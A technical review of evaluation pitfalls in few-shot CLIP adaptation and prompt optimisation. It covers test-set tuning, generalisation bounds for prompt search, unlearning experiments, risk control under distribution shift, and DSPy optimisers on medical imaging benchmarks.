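A clear case of settings chosen on test data came to light in October 2026. GDA-CLIP is a method that models the image embeddings of each class as a Gaussian distribution, with one covariance matrix for all classes. It computes class scores g(x) from these distributions and adds them to CLIP's usual scores a(x):

z(x) = a(x) + α g(x)

Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues (2026), in *LE-GDA*, reported that the reference code tuned α for ImageNet on the same 50,000 images it used for evaluation. These images are the official validation set, which researchers use for evaluation because the standard few-shot protocol has no separate test split for ImageNet. For the other ten datasets, the code used separate validation images. In their own ImageNet experiments, Maniamfu and colleagues chose settings on 10 of the 50 validation images in each class and evaluated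 on the other 40.

The inflation from this error is probably small. The search fitted one number to 50,000 images, and at an accuracy of about 70% the standard error on that many images is only 0.2 points. Having labels with which to choose α can matter far more, even when the test is clean. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, set GDA-CLIP's α in three ways and averaged the accuracy over nine datasets and five dual-encoder models:

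| How α was set | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 57.8 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| Estimated from the shots | 64.6 | 70.8 | 75.7 | 79.0 |
| Tuned on held-out labels | 70.2 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

With two shots per class, choosing the value with held-out labels scores 12.4 points higher than using the fixed value and 5.6 points higher than estimating it from the shots. This gain would also appear on fresh test images, so it isn't selection optimism, but someone with only two labelled images per class can't obtain it. By 16 shots, the three choices are within half a point of one another.

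### What perfect tuning could deliver

Li and colleagues also asked how much accuracy a family of methods could gain from an ideal choice of setting. The methods represent class c by a blend of two vectors,

p_c = λ m_c + (1 − λ) t_c

where m_c is the average embedding of the training images, t_c is the text embedding, and λ is the blending ratio. To find an upper bound, Li and colleagues tried 101 ratios and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test labels. No honest way of choosing a single ratio from the same list can beat this.

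They compared this bound with a leave-one-out estimate, which needs only the shots. For each candidate ratio, the program removes each training image in turn from its class average and tries to classify that image. It then picks the ratio that classified the most images correctly. Averaged over 2 to 16 shots, this gave 71.9% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for the ratio chosen on the test labels. CLAP reached 75.2% without labels beyond the shots. With four or more shots, its lead over the blend tuned on the test labels averaged 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.7).

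For this family, choosing a better method matters more than improving the ratio. The bound doesn't cover learned prompts, which can change the class embeddings in many more ways than a single ratio can. The exact formula doesn't cover Tip-Adapter either, but Li and colleagues still tuned it on the test labels, and it averaged 72.1%.

Using test labels to choose settings inflated accuracy more when there were more settings to choose. On one of the networks, Li and colleagues gave each class its own ratio. This raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the best single ratio when they fitted and scored the ratios on the same test images, but the gain disappeared when they fitted them on half of the images and scored them on the other half.

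Theory was no substitute for labels here. The usual argument for blending is that the image average is noisy and the text embedding is biased, so a mixture should be closer to the true class average. Minimising the expected squared distance to that average gives

λ* = g² / (g² + v)

where g is the distance between the text embedding and the true average, and v is the variance of the image average. Estimated from the shots, this ratio averaged 0.96, which nearly discards the text, while the most accurate ratio averaged 0.33. The formula cost 8.5 points of accuracy. About 78% of the squared distance between text and image prototypes is an offset common to all classes. Such an offset has much less effect on which class wins than the formula assumes.

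The best ratio also depends on the prompt. Replacing a generic template with one adapted to the dataset lowered the best ratio by 0.031 on average and the leave-one-out estimate by 0.030. Anyone who tunes a prompt with the other settings fixed may therefore be evaluating the new prompt under settings that suit the old one.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, are less optimistic about choosing settings from the shots. With one image per class, there are no spare images to hold out for cross-validation. With a few more, cross-validation compares settings on training sets smaller than the final one, and the best settings can depend on the size of the set. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-small, an image model without a text network, on ten one-shot training sets from EuroSAT. The best number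 of epochs ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the pretrained layers varied by a factor of 25.

Luo and colleagues recommend training with several settings and combining the predictions. On one-shot EuroSAT tasks, nine combinations of learning rates scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, with an average of 60.0%. Combining predictions across learning rates gave 70.2%, which nearly matched the best combination without the need to identify it. Their result probably differs from Li and colleagues' because Li and colleagues had to choose only one number, and small errors in it reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas Luo and colleagues had to choose several interacting settings, and a modest change in the learning rate could halve the accuracy.

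### Prompts adjusted to each test image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which optimises the prompt on each unlabelled test image, starts by making many altered copies of the image. It runs CLIP on all of them and keeps the copies with the most confident predictions. It averages those predictions into one probability p̄_c per class, then adjusts the prompt vectors to reduce the entropy

H = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

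The entropy is low when the model confidently predicts the same class for the copies. It doesn't measure whether that class is correct, so the adjustment can also strengthen a mistake.

Many later papers claimed improvements over TPT, often copying its published scores instead of re-running it. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) re-ran 15 test-time methods with the same model checkpoints, test data and prompt template. They kept the settings that each method's developers recommended, so the comparison equalises the test conditions but not how much each method had been tuned. The table shows average accuracy for three methods that adapt to one image at a time, using CLIP's ResNet-50 and SigLIP, a dual-encoder model trained with a different loss.

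| Method | CLIP, ten datasets | CLIP, ImageNet variants | SigLIP, ten datasets | SigLIP, ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.84 | 40.70 | 73.89 | 67.34 |
| TPT | 57.80 | 43.83 | 74.12 | 68.23 |
| TPS | 56.86 | 43.80 | 73.68 | 72.17 |
| ZERO | 55.76 | 44.24 | 71.41 | 72.44 |

On the ten datasets, TPT beat every later single-image method with both models. Sheng and colleagues concluded that the later methods brought only limited gains. This holds for CLIP, where the best later single-image method leads TPT by 0.4 points on the ImageNet variants. But with SigLIP, ZERO leads TPT by 4.2 points on the variants. ZERO takes a vote among the confident copies instead of tuning a prompt, so much of the benefit on unusual images may come from looking at several versions of the image. Some methods that also use earlier test images did better on the ten datasets, and the best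 reached 59.38% with CLIP.

TPT improved a learned prompt less than a hand-written one. Starting from CoOp, it raised average accuracy on the ten datasets from 56.20% to 57.12%, below the 57.80% it reached from the hand-written prompt. Sheng and colleagues also found that higher accuracy often came with worse scores on their other measures, including calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) and robustness.

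### Does CLIP already know the test classes?

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but it probably contained many pictures of the classes in these benchmarks. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tried to find out how few-shot methods would perform if CLIP had not already learned these classes. They made CLIP unlearn the classes of one dataset at a time, then trained each method on a few images from that dataset.

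The unlearning procedure looks for weights that matter much more for the target classes than for other data. It measures the importance of each weight θ_i by its Fisher information, which is based on the squared gradient of the loss. This gives F_f,i on the data to forget and F_r,i on a sample of data to retain. Whenever F_f,i > αF_r,i, the procedure shrinks the weight:

θ_i → βθ_i, where β = min(λF_r,i / F_f,i, 1)

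α controls how selective the procedure is, and λ controls how strongly it shrinks the weights. After unlearning, CLIP averaged 3.5% accuracy on the target datasets without few-shot training. Its weighted average accuracy on five other datasets fell by less than 3 points.

Kravets and colleagues then tested 13 published methods on seven unlearned datasets, with 1 to 16 shots. Average accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points; CoOp, for example, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. Their own new method, SEPRES, fell only from 75.4% to 56.4%.

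To check that unlearning resembles a lack of exposure, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet. Some models never saw a chosen group of classes (dogs, birds or vehicles), while others saw all the classes and then unlearned the group. Averaged over the 13 methods and all shot counts, accuracy on the group was 6.7% for models that never saw it and 7.0% for models that unlearned it. They concluded that the two conditions are similar.

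The agreement is less convincing than it looks, because most methods barely learned anything in either condition. Both kinds of model scored between 4% and 8% on the missing classes before any few-shot training. SEPRES, which did learn, reached 41.8% with 16 shots on the unlearned models but only 24.0% on the models that had never seen the classes. Unlearning evidently left useful information about those classes in the models.

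The full-size CLIP shows a different problem. These are 16-shot accuracies after unlearning:

| Dataset | CoOp | CLIP-LoRA | PromptSRC | SEPRES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 94.8 |
| Flowers102 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 97.6 |
| UCF101 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 17.0 | 80.8 |

CLIP-LoRA trains small changes to the model's weights, and PromptSRC trains prompts for both the image and text networks, yet both stop at almost the same accuracy as CoOp on each dataset. SEPRES also trains prompts, but it adds a freely trainable vector to each class's final text embedding. It reaches 94.8% on Caltech101, which means the image network can still distinguish the classes. The text network is the most likely obstacle, as it may now give many class names embeddings that the other methods can't separate.

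That looks more like damage from unlearning than ordinary unfamiliarity. Caltech101 contains everyday objects, and a model trained without its photographs would normally still have learned the words for those objects. Results from the small ImageNet models can't show which explanation is right, because their text networks learned only from class names in short templates, so the name of an excluded dog breed could be a new word to them.

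The 55-point fall therefore shows that these methods depend heavily on what CLIP already knows about the classes, especially on the text side. This agrees with Luo and colleagues, who link CLIP-like models' poor results in specialised fields to class names that are rare in ordinary text. But the fall doesn't measure how much test images in the training data raised the benchmark scores, because unlearning removes knowledge of dogs whether it came from the benchmark's photographs or from any other dog picture on the web. Researchers could rule out overlap between images without altering the model's weights by testing on photographs taken after OpenAI collected CLIP's training data. If those photographs showed classes that didn't exist when the data was collected, the test would also rule out prior knowledge of the class.

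## Greedy word search for CLIP and the bounds on how far it can overfit

Unlike CoOp's vectors, which can take infinitely many values, a written prompt of a given length comes from a finite list. The size of that list and the number of labelled images are enough to calculate a limit on selection optimism. *Understanding Prompt Engineering May Not Require Rethinking Generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calculates such limits for CLIP, using a greedy word search to imitate excessive prompt engineering. The limits were close enough to the true error to be informative with tens of thousands of labelled images, but not with 20 images per class, where the search also produced prompts much worse than hand-written ones.

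### How the search works

The search gives every class its own prompt and extends all the prompts together, one token (a word or piece of a word) per round. Within a round it visits the classes in random order. For each class, it tries all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary as the next token, classifies the training images with each, and keeps the token that gives the highest accuracy. The prompts of the other classes stay as they are. For class k, the choice is

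next token = argmax_v accuracy(θ_1, …, θ_k ⊕ v, …, θ_K)

where θ_k is the prompt so far and ⊕ adds the token v to its end. The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to change an earlier token.

Ten classes with five tokens each require 50 of these steps and about 2.5 million trial prompts. This is feasible because the image embeddings never change, so each trial needs only one new text embedding. In the published pseudocode, every class starts from the same text, either empty or a phrase such as "a photo of a". The search therefore has to find the words that distinguish the classes, whereas CoOp always keeps the class name in the prompt. The resulting text often makes little sense, even when the search is limited to English words.

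### A bound from counting prompts

Let R be a prompt's true error on the development distribution and r its error on n labelled images, drawn independently from that distribution. For one prompt chosen before anyone sees the images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that r is too low by ε or more:

P(R − r ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With M prompts, the chance that at least one of them looks this much too good is at most M times as large. Setting M exp(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the uniform bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt on the list satisfies

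R ≤ r + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The square-root term is the penalty for choosing among prompts. It grows with ln M, the logarithm of the number of prompts, and shrinks as n increases. A smaller δ makes the guarantee more certain but the penalty larger. The bound covers every prompt on the list at once, so it holds no matter how long or sophisticated the search over that list is.

For K classes, L tokens per class and a vocabulary of V tokens, there are M = V^(KL) possible sets of prompts, so ln M = KL ln V. With CLIP's vocabulary, each token adds 10.8 to ln M. The table shows the penalty in several cases.

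| Possible prompts | Labelled examples | δ | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, 5 tokens each | 50,000 | 0.01 | 7.4 |
| Ten classes, 77 tokens each | 50,000 | 0.01 | 28.9 |
| One 200-token instruction | 150 | 0.01 | 269 |
| 20 prompts fixed in advance | 150 | 0.05 | 14.1 |
| One prompt fixed in advance | 150 | 0.05 | 10.0 |

The second case comes from the slides for the same work, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues' *Understanding prompt engineering does not require rethinking generalization* (2024). CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so a ten-class search on 50,000 images can overfit by at most 29 percentage points, regardless of which prompts are tried.

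The error margin is much smaller for a short list of prompts than for an open search. Testing 20 prompts on 150 examples gives a margin of 14 points, only 4 more than testing one prompt, and testing 1,000 gives about 18. An optimiser may write the 20 prompts using its training set, as long as it doesn't see the validation examples until the list is final. If it uses validation scores to write further prompts, M becomes the number of prompts it could have written, which is usually astronomical. This difference in M is a mathematical reason to freeze the list, as Fang and colleagues recommend. The 14-point margin is still larger than the gain from most prompt searches, but it is a worst case, and the expected gain from luck is much smaller.

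For the 200-token instruction, the bound gives no information, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the penalty to 10 points would take about 108,000 labelled examples. Better mathematics alone can't remove the problem, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved by constructing a worst case. They built a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in which every possible sample of N examples has its own prompt. That prompt makes the model succeed on those N examples and fail on all others. For this to work, the prompts only need to be long enough to outnumber the samples:

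L ≥ N(2 − ln ε) / ln V

With probability 1 − ε, the gap between accuracy on the sample and true accuracy is then at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1 and CLIP's vocabulary, the formula requires about 0.4 tokens per example, so a 60-token prompt could overfit 150 examples almost completely. To rule this out, a guarantee for long prompts needs further information about the model or about which prompts are plausible, even though nobody would expect an ordinary model to behave this way.

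### A bound that favours likely text

Most of the 49,408^50 possible prompts in the first case are gibberish, but the uniform bound gives each the same share of the permitted failure probability δ. If prompt θ instead gets a share δP(θ), where P is a probability distribution over prompts chosen before seeing the labelled images, the same argument replaces ln M with ln(1/P(θ)). Prompts with higher probability under P then have a smaller penalty.

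This is the idea behind PAC-Bayes bounds. P is called the prior, and Akinwande and colleagues used the language model LLaMA-7B to calculate it. Their version of the bound, due to McAllester, is

R ≤ r + √((D_KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

Q is a probability distribution over prompts that describes the outcome of the search, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far it is from the prior. Since the search returns a single set of prompts θ̂, Q puts all its probability there and the divergence becomes

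D_KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(θ̂)) = −Σ_i Σ_j ln p_LM(token j of class i | earlier tokens)

A token that the language model assigns a probability of 1 in 20 adds only 3.0 to this sum, compared with 10.8 under a uniform prior. The remaining terms, ln(n/δ) + 2, are small and come from the required confidence and the general form of the theorem. The bound still holds if the search returns strange text, but the penalty is larger.

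### How close the bounds came

Akinwande and colleagues ran the search on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects. For ImageNet, they report results only for a hand-written prompt. The figures are error rates in percent, and δ is 0.01.

| Dataset and prompt | CLIP network | Training error | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound | Uniform bound |
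|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greedy | ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10, greedy | ViT-L/14 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100, greedy | ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, greedy | ViT-L/14 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 26.6 | 47.1 |
| OfficeHome, greedy | ViT-B/16 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 28.1 | 63.5 |
| OfficeHome, greedy | ViT-L/14 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 26.0 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet, hand-written | ViT-L/14 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 44.8 |

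The uniform figures match the formula for ten tokens per class. (The table omits the hand-written prompts for OfficeHome and for the satellite dataset fMoW, because their published error rates look like mistakes.)

Every bound holds, and the language-model prior tightens all of them considerably. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, it reduces the penalty from 10.5 points to 4.0. On ImageNet, the PAC-Bayes bound is 6.3 points above the test error. The best earlier bound that Akinwande and colleagues cite for a neural network trained on ImageNet was 40.9%, and it used part of the training data to set the prior.

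The paper concluded that prompt engineering doesn't seem to overfit. That is fair if it means that test error stayed within 5 points of training error, but the gap is large compared with the gain from the search. With the larger network, the hand-written prompts for CIFAR-100 had an error of 22.1% on both training and test images. Greedy search lowered training error by 7.9 points but test error by only 4.1, so nearly half of the improvement in training error came from selecting prompts that happened to suit the training images. On CIFAR-10, the reductions were 1.7 and 1.2 points.

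The bounds also could not have shown that the search was worthwhile, because they only guarantee an error below 26.6% on CIFAR-100, and the hand-written prompt's error is 22.1%. The 10,000 test images give a much tighter limit. Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed prompt adds 1.5 points to the test error of 18.0%, giving a limit of 19.5% at the same confidence. Someone with enough labelled images to set some aside is therefore better off testing on them. The bounds are more useful for explaining why searches on large training sets overfit so little, and for choosing between prompts.

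As a guide to choosing, the PAC-Bayes bound did better than training error. Among the prompts with the lowest training errors, those that fitted the training images best often did worse on the test, but a lower bound still tended to go with a lower test error. Akinwande and colleagues therefore changed the search to maximise

−r + β ln p_LM(v | earlier tokens)

where β sets the weight of the penalty on unlikely tokens. On CIFAR-10 this gave tighter bounds at similar accuracy, although the prompts were hardly more readable. They also limited the search to the tokens that LLaMA considered likely after the class names, which in the strictest version left 185 of its 32,000 tokens. The bounds tightened again, but errors rose slightly.

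Another experiment assigned random labels to some of the training images. A large neural network trained in the usual way can memorise such labels, reaching high training accuracy even though they are unrelated to the images. Greedy search with five tokens per class could not memorise them, and its training and test accuracy fell together as the share of random labels rose. The uniform bound already implies this for CIFAR-10. If all the labels are random, every prompt has a true error of 90%, so with 99% probability no set of five-token prompts gets more than about 17% of the 50,000 training labels right. A linear probe also failed to fit the random labels, with an accuracy of 13.6%, so this resistance isn't unique to written prompts.

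All these bounds assume that OpenAI trained CLIP's image network without the images used in the search, which possible pretraining overlap makes uncertain.

### Twenty images per class

The results are very different with small training sets. Akinwande and colleagues repeated the search with 20 images per class, using the larger network, and compared it with a linear probe. The figures are again error rates in percent.

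| Dataset | Method | Training error | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Greedy search | 2.0 | 13.8 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probe | 0.0 | 3.8 | 259.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Greedy search | 15.6 | 36.7 | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear probe | 0.0 | 19.8 | 371.5 |

Selection optimism is now 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. The hand-written prompts had test errors of 4.0% and 22.1%, so both times the search made the classifier much worse even though its training error looked better. Starting without class names probably contributed, because a search that only rewords the text around a fixed name has fewer ways to go wrong. More data helped quickly, and with about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in total, the error was already less than 2 points higher than with all 50,000.

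The PAC-Bayes bounds stay below 100%, unlike the uniform bounds of 168% and 180%, but an upper limit of 63% is of little use when the actual error is 14%. A tighter bound also does not mean a better classifier. The linear probe had a far lower test error than greedy search on both datasets, but its bounds are meaningless because its weights are continuous and have an enormous range of possible settings. Learned prompt vectors have the same problem. Even if each of the 2,048 numbers in a four-vector CoOp prompt had only 16 bits, there would be 2^32,768 possible prompts, and the uniform penalty for training on 16 images from each ImageNet class would be about 84 points.

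### Perplexity as a penalty during the search

A language model's prior helps more when it is conditioned on information about the task. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applied this idea to written instructions for detecting hate speech in online comments with Gemini 2.0 Flash. An optimiser revised the instruction over 200 steps, using 150 to 300 labelled comments. In one run it maximised accuracy, and in the others it minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was the probability a language model gave to the instruction with no context, after a short description of the task, or after text optimised to make the successful prompts from an earlier run more likely.

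| Instruction | Context for the prior | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Task description | 17.5 | 14.5 | 149.7 |
| Tuned for accuracy | Task description | 8.7 | 14.1 | 163.0 |
| Tuned for the bound | None | 13.3 | 14.9 | 88.2 |
| Tuned for the bound | Task description | 13.1 | 11.2 | 46.8 |
| Tuned for the bound | Optimised text | 13.3 | 10.4 | 69.5 |

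Tuning for accuracy halved the training error but lowered the test error by only 0.4 points. The resulting instruction was a long definition that listed characteristics such as race and religion, and it had a log-likelihood of −83. The instruction tuned for the bound with a task description was "Is this hate speech?", which had a log-likelihood of −17. It had a higher training error than the accuracy-tuned instruction, but its test error was 2.9 points lower.

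This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, and the optimiser tested different instructions on different numbers of comments. Penalising unlikely text wasn't enough by itself, since the version without context had the highest test error. The best bound, 46.8%, is barely below the 50% error of random guessing on a yes/no question. With the optimised prior, the guarantee is valid only if the errors are counted on examples that weren't used to shape the prior.

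Madras and colleagues describe their method as perplexity regularisation. Perplexity is a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ln p(w_i | earlier words))

Perplexity averages over the N words, whereas the PAC-Bayes penalty sums over them, so a long instruction in ordinary English can have low perplexity and still have a large penalty.

Learned prompt vectors contain no words, so *PLPP* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a substitute. It compares each vector with CLIP's word embeddings to find the closest words, converts the text network's output at that position back into word probabilities, and penalises the vectors when the two disagree. Adding this penalty to PromptSRC raised average accuracy on new classes from 76.10% to 76.70% across the usual 11 datasets and left base-class accuracy almost unchanged. The penalty provides no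 bound on overfitting. It also measures consistency between the network's input and output more than natural wording, because CLIP's text network never learned to predict the next word.

### Why the guarantee ends when the data change

A prompt can satisfy a tight bound and still fail in deployment. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe instructions that do well on fresh examples from the original source but lose accuracy on harder or related tasks. They attribute this to narrow rules that accumulate during the search, such as an instruction in a counting task to treat tomatoes as vegetables. If that convention holds throughout the development data, the rule raises true accuracy there and no fresh sample from the same source will expose it. Their measure of the problem is

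I(p) = |p| · (1 − s̄(p))

where |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt and s̄(p) is the average relevance of its rules across possible inputs, from 0 to 1. A long prompt scores badly only if its rules are narrow. An optimiser can count tokens exactly, but relevance is harder, so TextReg asks a language model whether each revision has made the rules narrower. On shifted reasoning tasks, it improved accuracy by up to 11.8% over TextGrad, a widely used prompt optimiser.

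The bounds can't account for such rules because they limit selection optimism but not the loss to shift. For any prompt, the deployment error R_T satisfies

R_T ≤ R + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the development and deployment distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. If 20% of the deployment images are of a kind absent from the development data, this distance is at least 0.2 and the error could rise by 20 points. A shorter prompt or a larger development set doesn't reduce this term. A useful guarantee for deployment needs data from deployment.

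### Prompt Risk Control and importance weighting

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) screens a fixed list of candidate prompts. It calculates an upper bound on a chosen risk for each candidate and keeps those whose bound is below a limit α. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the remaining prompts have a risk within that limit. The user can then choose among them by some other measure. If no prompt passes, the method returns an empty list.

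The risk can be the average error or a measure of the worst results. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues screened 20 prompts for a chatbot, requiring that at least 92.5% of its answers have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit on test data, while the most helpful prompt that passed the screening met it. In its basic form, the guarantee requires a validation set drawn from the deployment distribution.

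Zollo and colleagues extended it to covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. The user needs labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled examples from deployment. Every labelled example gets an importance weight,

w(x) = d_T(x) / d_S(x)

which is the density of input x in deployment divided by its density in the old source. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose portable machines took 20% of the labelled X-rays at one hospital and take 60% of those at the next. If nothing else differs, portable scans have a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 0.5. The program keeps each labelled example with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest weight, here 3. From 1,000 labelled scans it keeps all 200 portable ones and about 133 of the other 800. The remaining 333 scans have the new hospital's proportions, so an ordinary bound calculated from them applies there. The cost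 is a smaller sample. For one fixed prompt and δ = 0.05, the penalty rises from 3.9 points to 6.7.

In practice nobody knows the weights, so Zollo and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish labelled examples from deployment examples. With equal numbers of each, an input that the classifier gives a 75% probability of coming from deployment gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. They also put a confidence interval around each weight. If the widest interval has width ε, they add ε/(1 − ε) to a bound on the error rate to allow for the uncertainty. A width of 0.1 adds about 11 percentage points, and the correction fails if ε reaches 1.

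The guarantee therefore requires that the unlabelled examples be a fair sample of the deployment data and that the densities vary smoothly enough for the weights to be estimated. The old source must also contain every kind of input found in deployment, because no weight can make up for a missing kind. A new scanner could violate this last condition if all its images look different from the old ones. Under concept shift, the weighted bound can be wrong even if the weights are exact.

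Zollo and colleagues tested the extension on one chatbot prompt. They had 40,000 scored answers to ordinary requests and 38,961 unscored requests from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The standard bound on median toxicity failed because it was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083 on the hostile requests. The weighted bound of 0.01541 held but was almost 19 times the actual value.

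Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, measured how much is lost by estimating the weights instead of knowing them. They studied systems that may decline to answer, and tried to guarantee both a maximum error rate among the answers given and a minimum share of questions answered. They proved that if a procedure knows only an upper limit on the weights, it cannot do this reliably with any amount of data. Their practical method therefore assumes that the inputs fall into groups specified in advance, with a constant weight within each group. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method that knew the true weights issued 583 guarantees and the practical method issued 8. None of the guarantees was violated. When they applied the practical method to a question-answering system moving from Wikipedia articles to news stories, it issued no guarantee.

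If correct answers arrive during deployment, a system can keep adjusting its risk threshold instead of relying on a guarantee made beforehand. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested a rule that gives more weight to past inputs similar to the current one and falls back on recent inputs when none are similar. They proved that continual adjustment controls the long-run rate of violations whatever the weights are. In their tests on real model outputs, every method that kept adjusting reached the target, and similarity weighting did about as well as a middling choice of how many recent examples to use.

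## DSPy prompt optimisers on five medical imaging tasks

Optimisers for generative VLMs now write prompts that can be hundreds of words long. Bounds based on counting prompts are uninformative at that length, so the evidence has to come from test scores. *Prompt Triage* (Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) tested four optimisers on ten open models and five medical imaging tasks. The best of the four tuned prompts beat the seed prompt in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and task, with a median relative gain of 53%. All the test images came from the same datasets as the tuning images, so these results can't show whether the prompts would work at another hospital.

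### The five tasks

The four optimisers are part of DSPy, an open-source framework in which a developer specifies a task's inputs, outputs and scoring rule, and a program chooses the prompt's wording. For each task, Singhvi and colleagues drew 500 examples from the training set, ran every optimiser on them and scored the resulting prompts on a separate test set. They did this three times with different samples and averaged the scores. The optimisers started from prompts used in an earlier study of VLMs in medicine. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. One, MedGemma 4B, is a version of Google's Gemma trained further on medical data.

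| Task | What the model does | Score | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Answers questions about radiology images | Quasi-exact match | 451 |
| GastroVision | Picks the class of an endoscopy image | F1 | 1,586 |
| CheXpert | Lists the abnormalities in a chest X-ray | F1 | 265 |
| DDI skin tone | Picks one of three skin-tone groups | Exact match | 104 |
| DDI diagnosis | Names three possible skin diseases | Correct disease among the three | 104 |

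F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's reported findings that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct findings that the model reported). All scores here run from 0 to 100.

### How the optimisers search

The simplest of the four, BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch (random search for short), keeps the seed's instruction and adds worked examples. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model answers training examples, and the program keeps the runs that score above a threshold. It then puts together random sets of these runs, tries each set in the prompt and returns the one with the highest score on the training data or on a part reserved for validation. A run includes the model's reasoning, which the program accepts without checking if the answer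 was right. A lucky guess can therefore end up in the prompt as an example.

MIPROv2, a later version of the MIPRO optimiser from the same paper, also searches over instructions. It collects sets of worked examples in the same way, then has a language model draft a list of instructions. According to DSPy, the language model drafts these from the program's code, the data and records of earlier runs. In the last stage, each trial pairs one instruction with one set of examples and scores the pair on a small random batch. A tree-structured Parzen estimator, a type of statistical model, uses these scores to propose a promising pair for the next trial. At regular intervals, MIPRO takes the pair with the best average score so far and scores it on the full training set. It returns the pair with the highest score on the full set.

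SIMBA focuses on examples that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. With DSPy's default settings, it runs for eight rounds. In each round, it takes a batch of 32 training examples and runs the model six times on each, using prompts from a pool of candidates. It picks each prompt with probability proportional to exp(s/0.2), where s is the prompt's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt that averages 0.8 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that averages 0.6.

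SIMBA then ranks the examples by the gap between their best and worst runs. Starting with the largest gaps, it makes new prompts by either adding a successful run as a worked example or having a language model compare good and bad runs to write a rule. It scores up to seven new prompts on the same 32 examples and saves the best one. After the last round, it scores the seed and six of the eight round winners on the entire training set and returns the prompt with the highest score.

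GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises only the instruction. It divides the training data into one part for writing prompts and another for comparing them. In each round, it runs a prompt on a few examples from the writing part. A language model then uses the prompt, the answers, their scores and any written feedback to identify what went wrong and revise the instruction. If the revised prompt scores higher on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool of candidate prompts and scores it on the whole comparison part.

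To choose the prompt that starts the next round, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score on each comparison example. It discards any prompt that another one matches or beats on every example, then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which it is best. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore start the next round if it is the only one that gets the model to recognise a rare disease. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the comparison examples.

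SIMBA's default settings can produce more selection optimism than GEPA's split, because SIMBA's eight batches cover 256 of the 500 examples and its final comparison includes those 256.

### Absolute scores

The table gives the average score over the ten models. The optimisers' averages are calculated from the scores for individual models, because the averages Singhvi and colleagues print don't match those scores. For example, they print 56.5 for SIMBA on skin tone, but the ten scores average 73.5.

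| Task | Seed | Random search | MIPROv2 | SIMBA | GEPA | Best of four for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 41.8 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| GastroVision | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 25.0 |
| CheXpert | 18.2 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 21.6 | 20.3 | 22.8 |
| DDI skin tone | 31.3 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 73.5 | 66.0 | 77.2 |
| DDI diagnosis | 12.9 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 28.1 |

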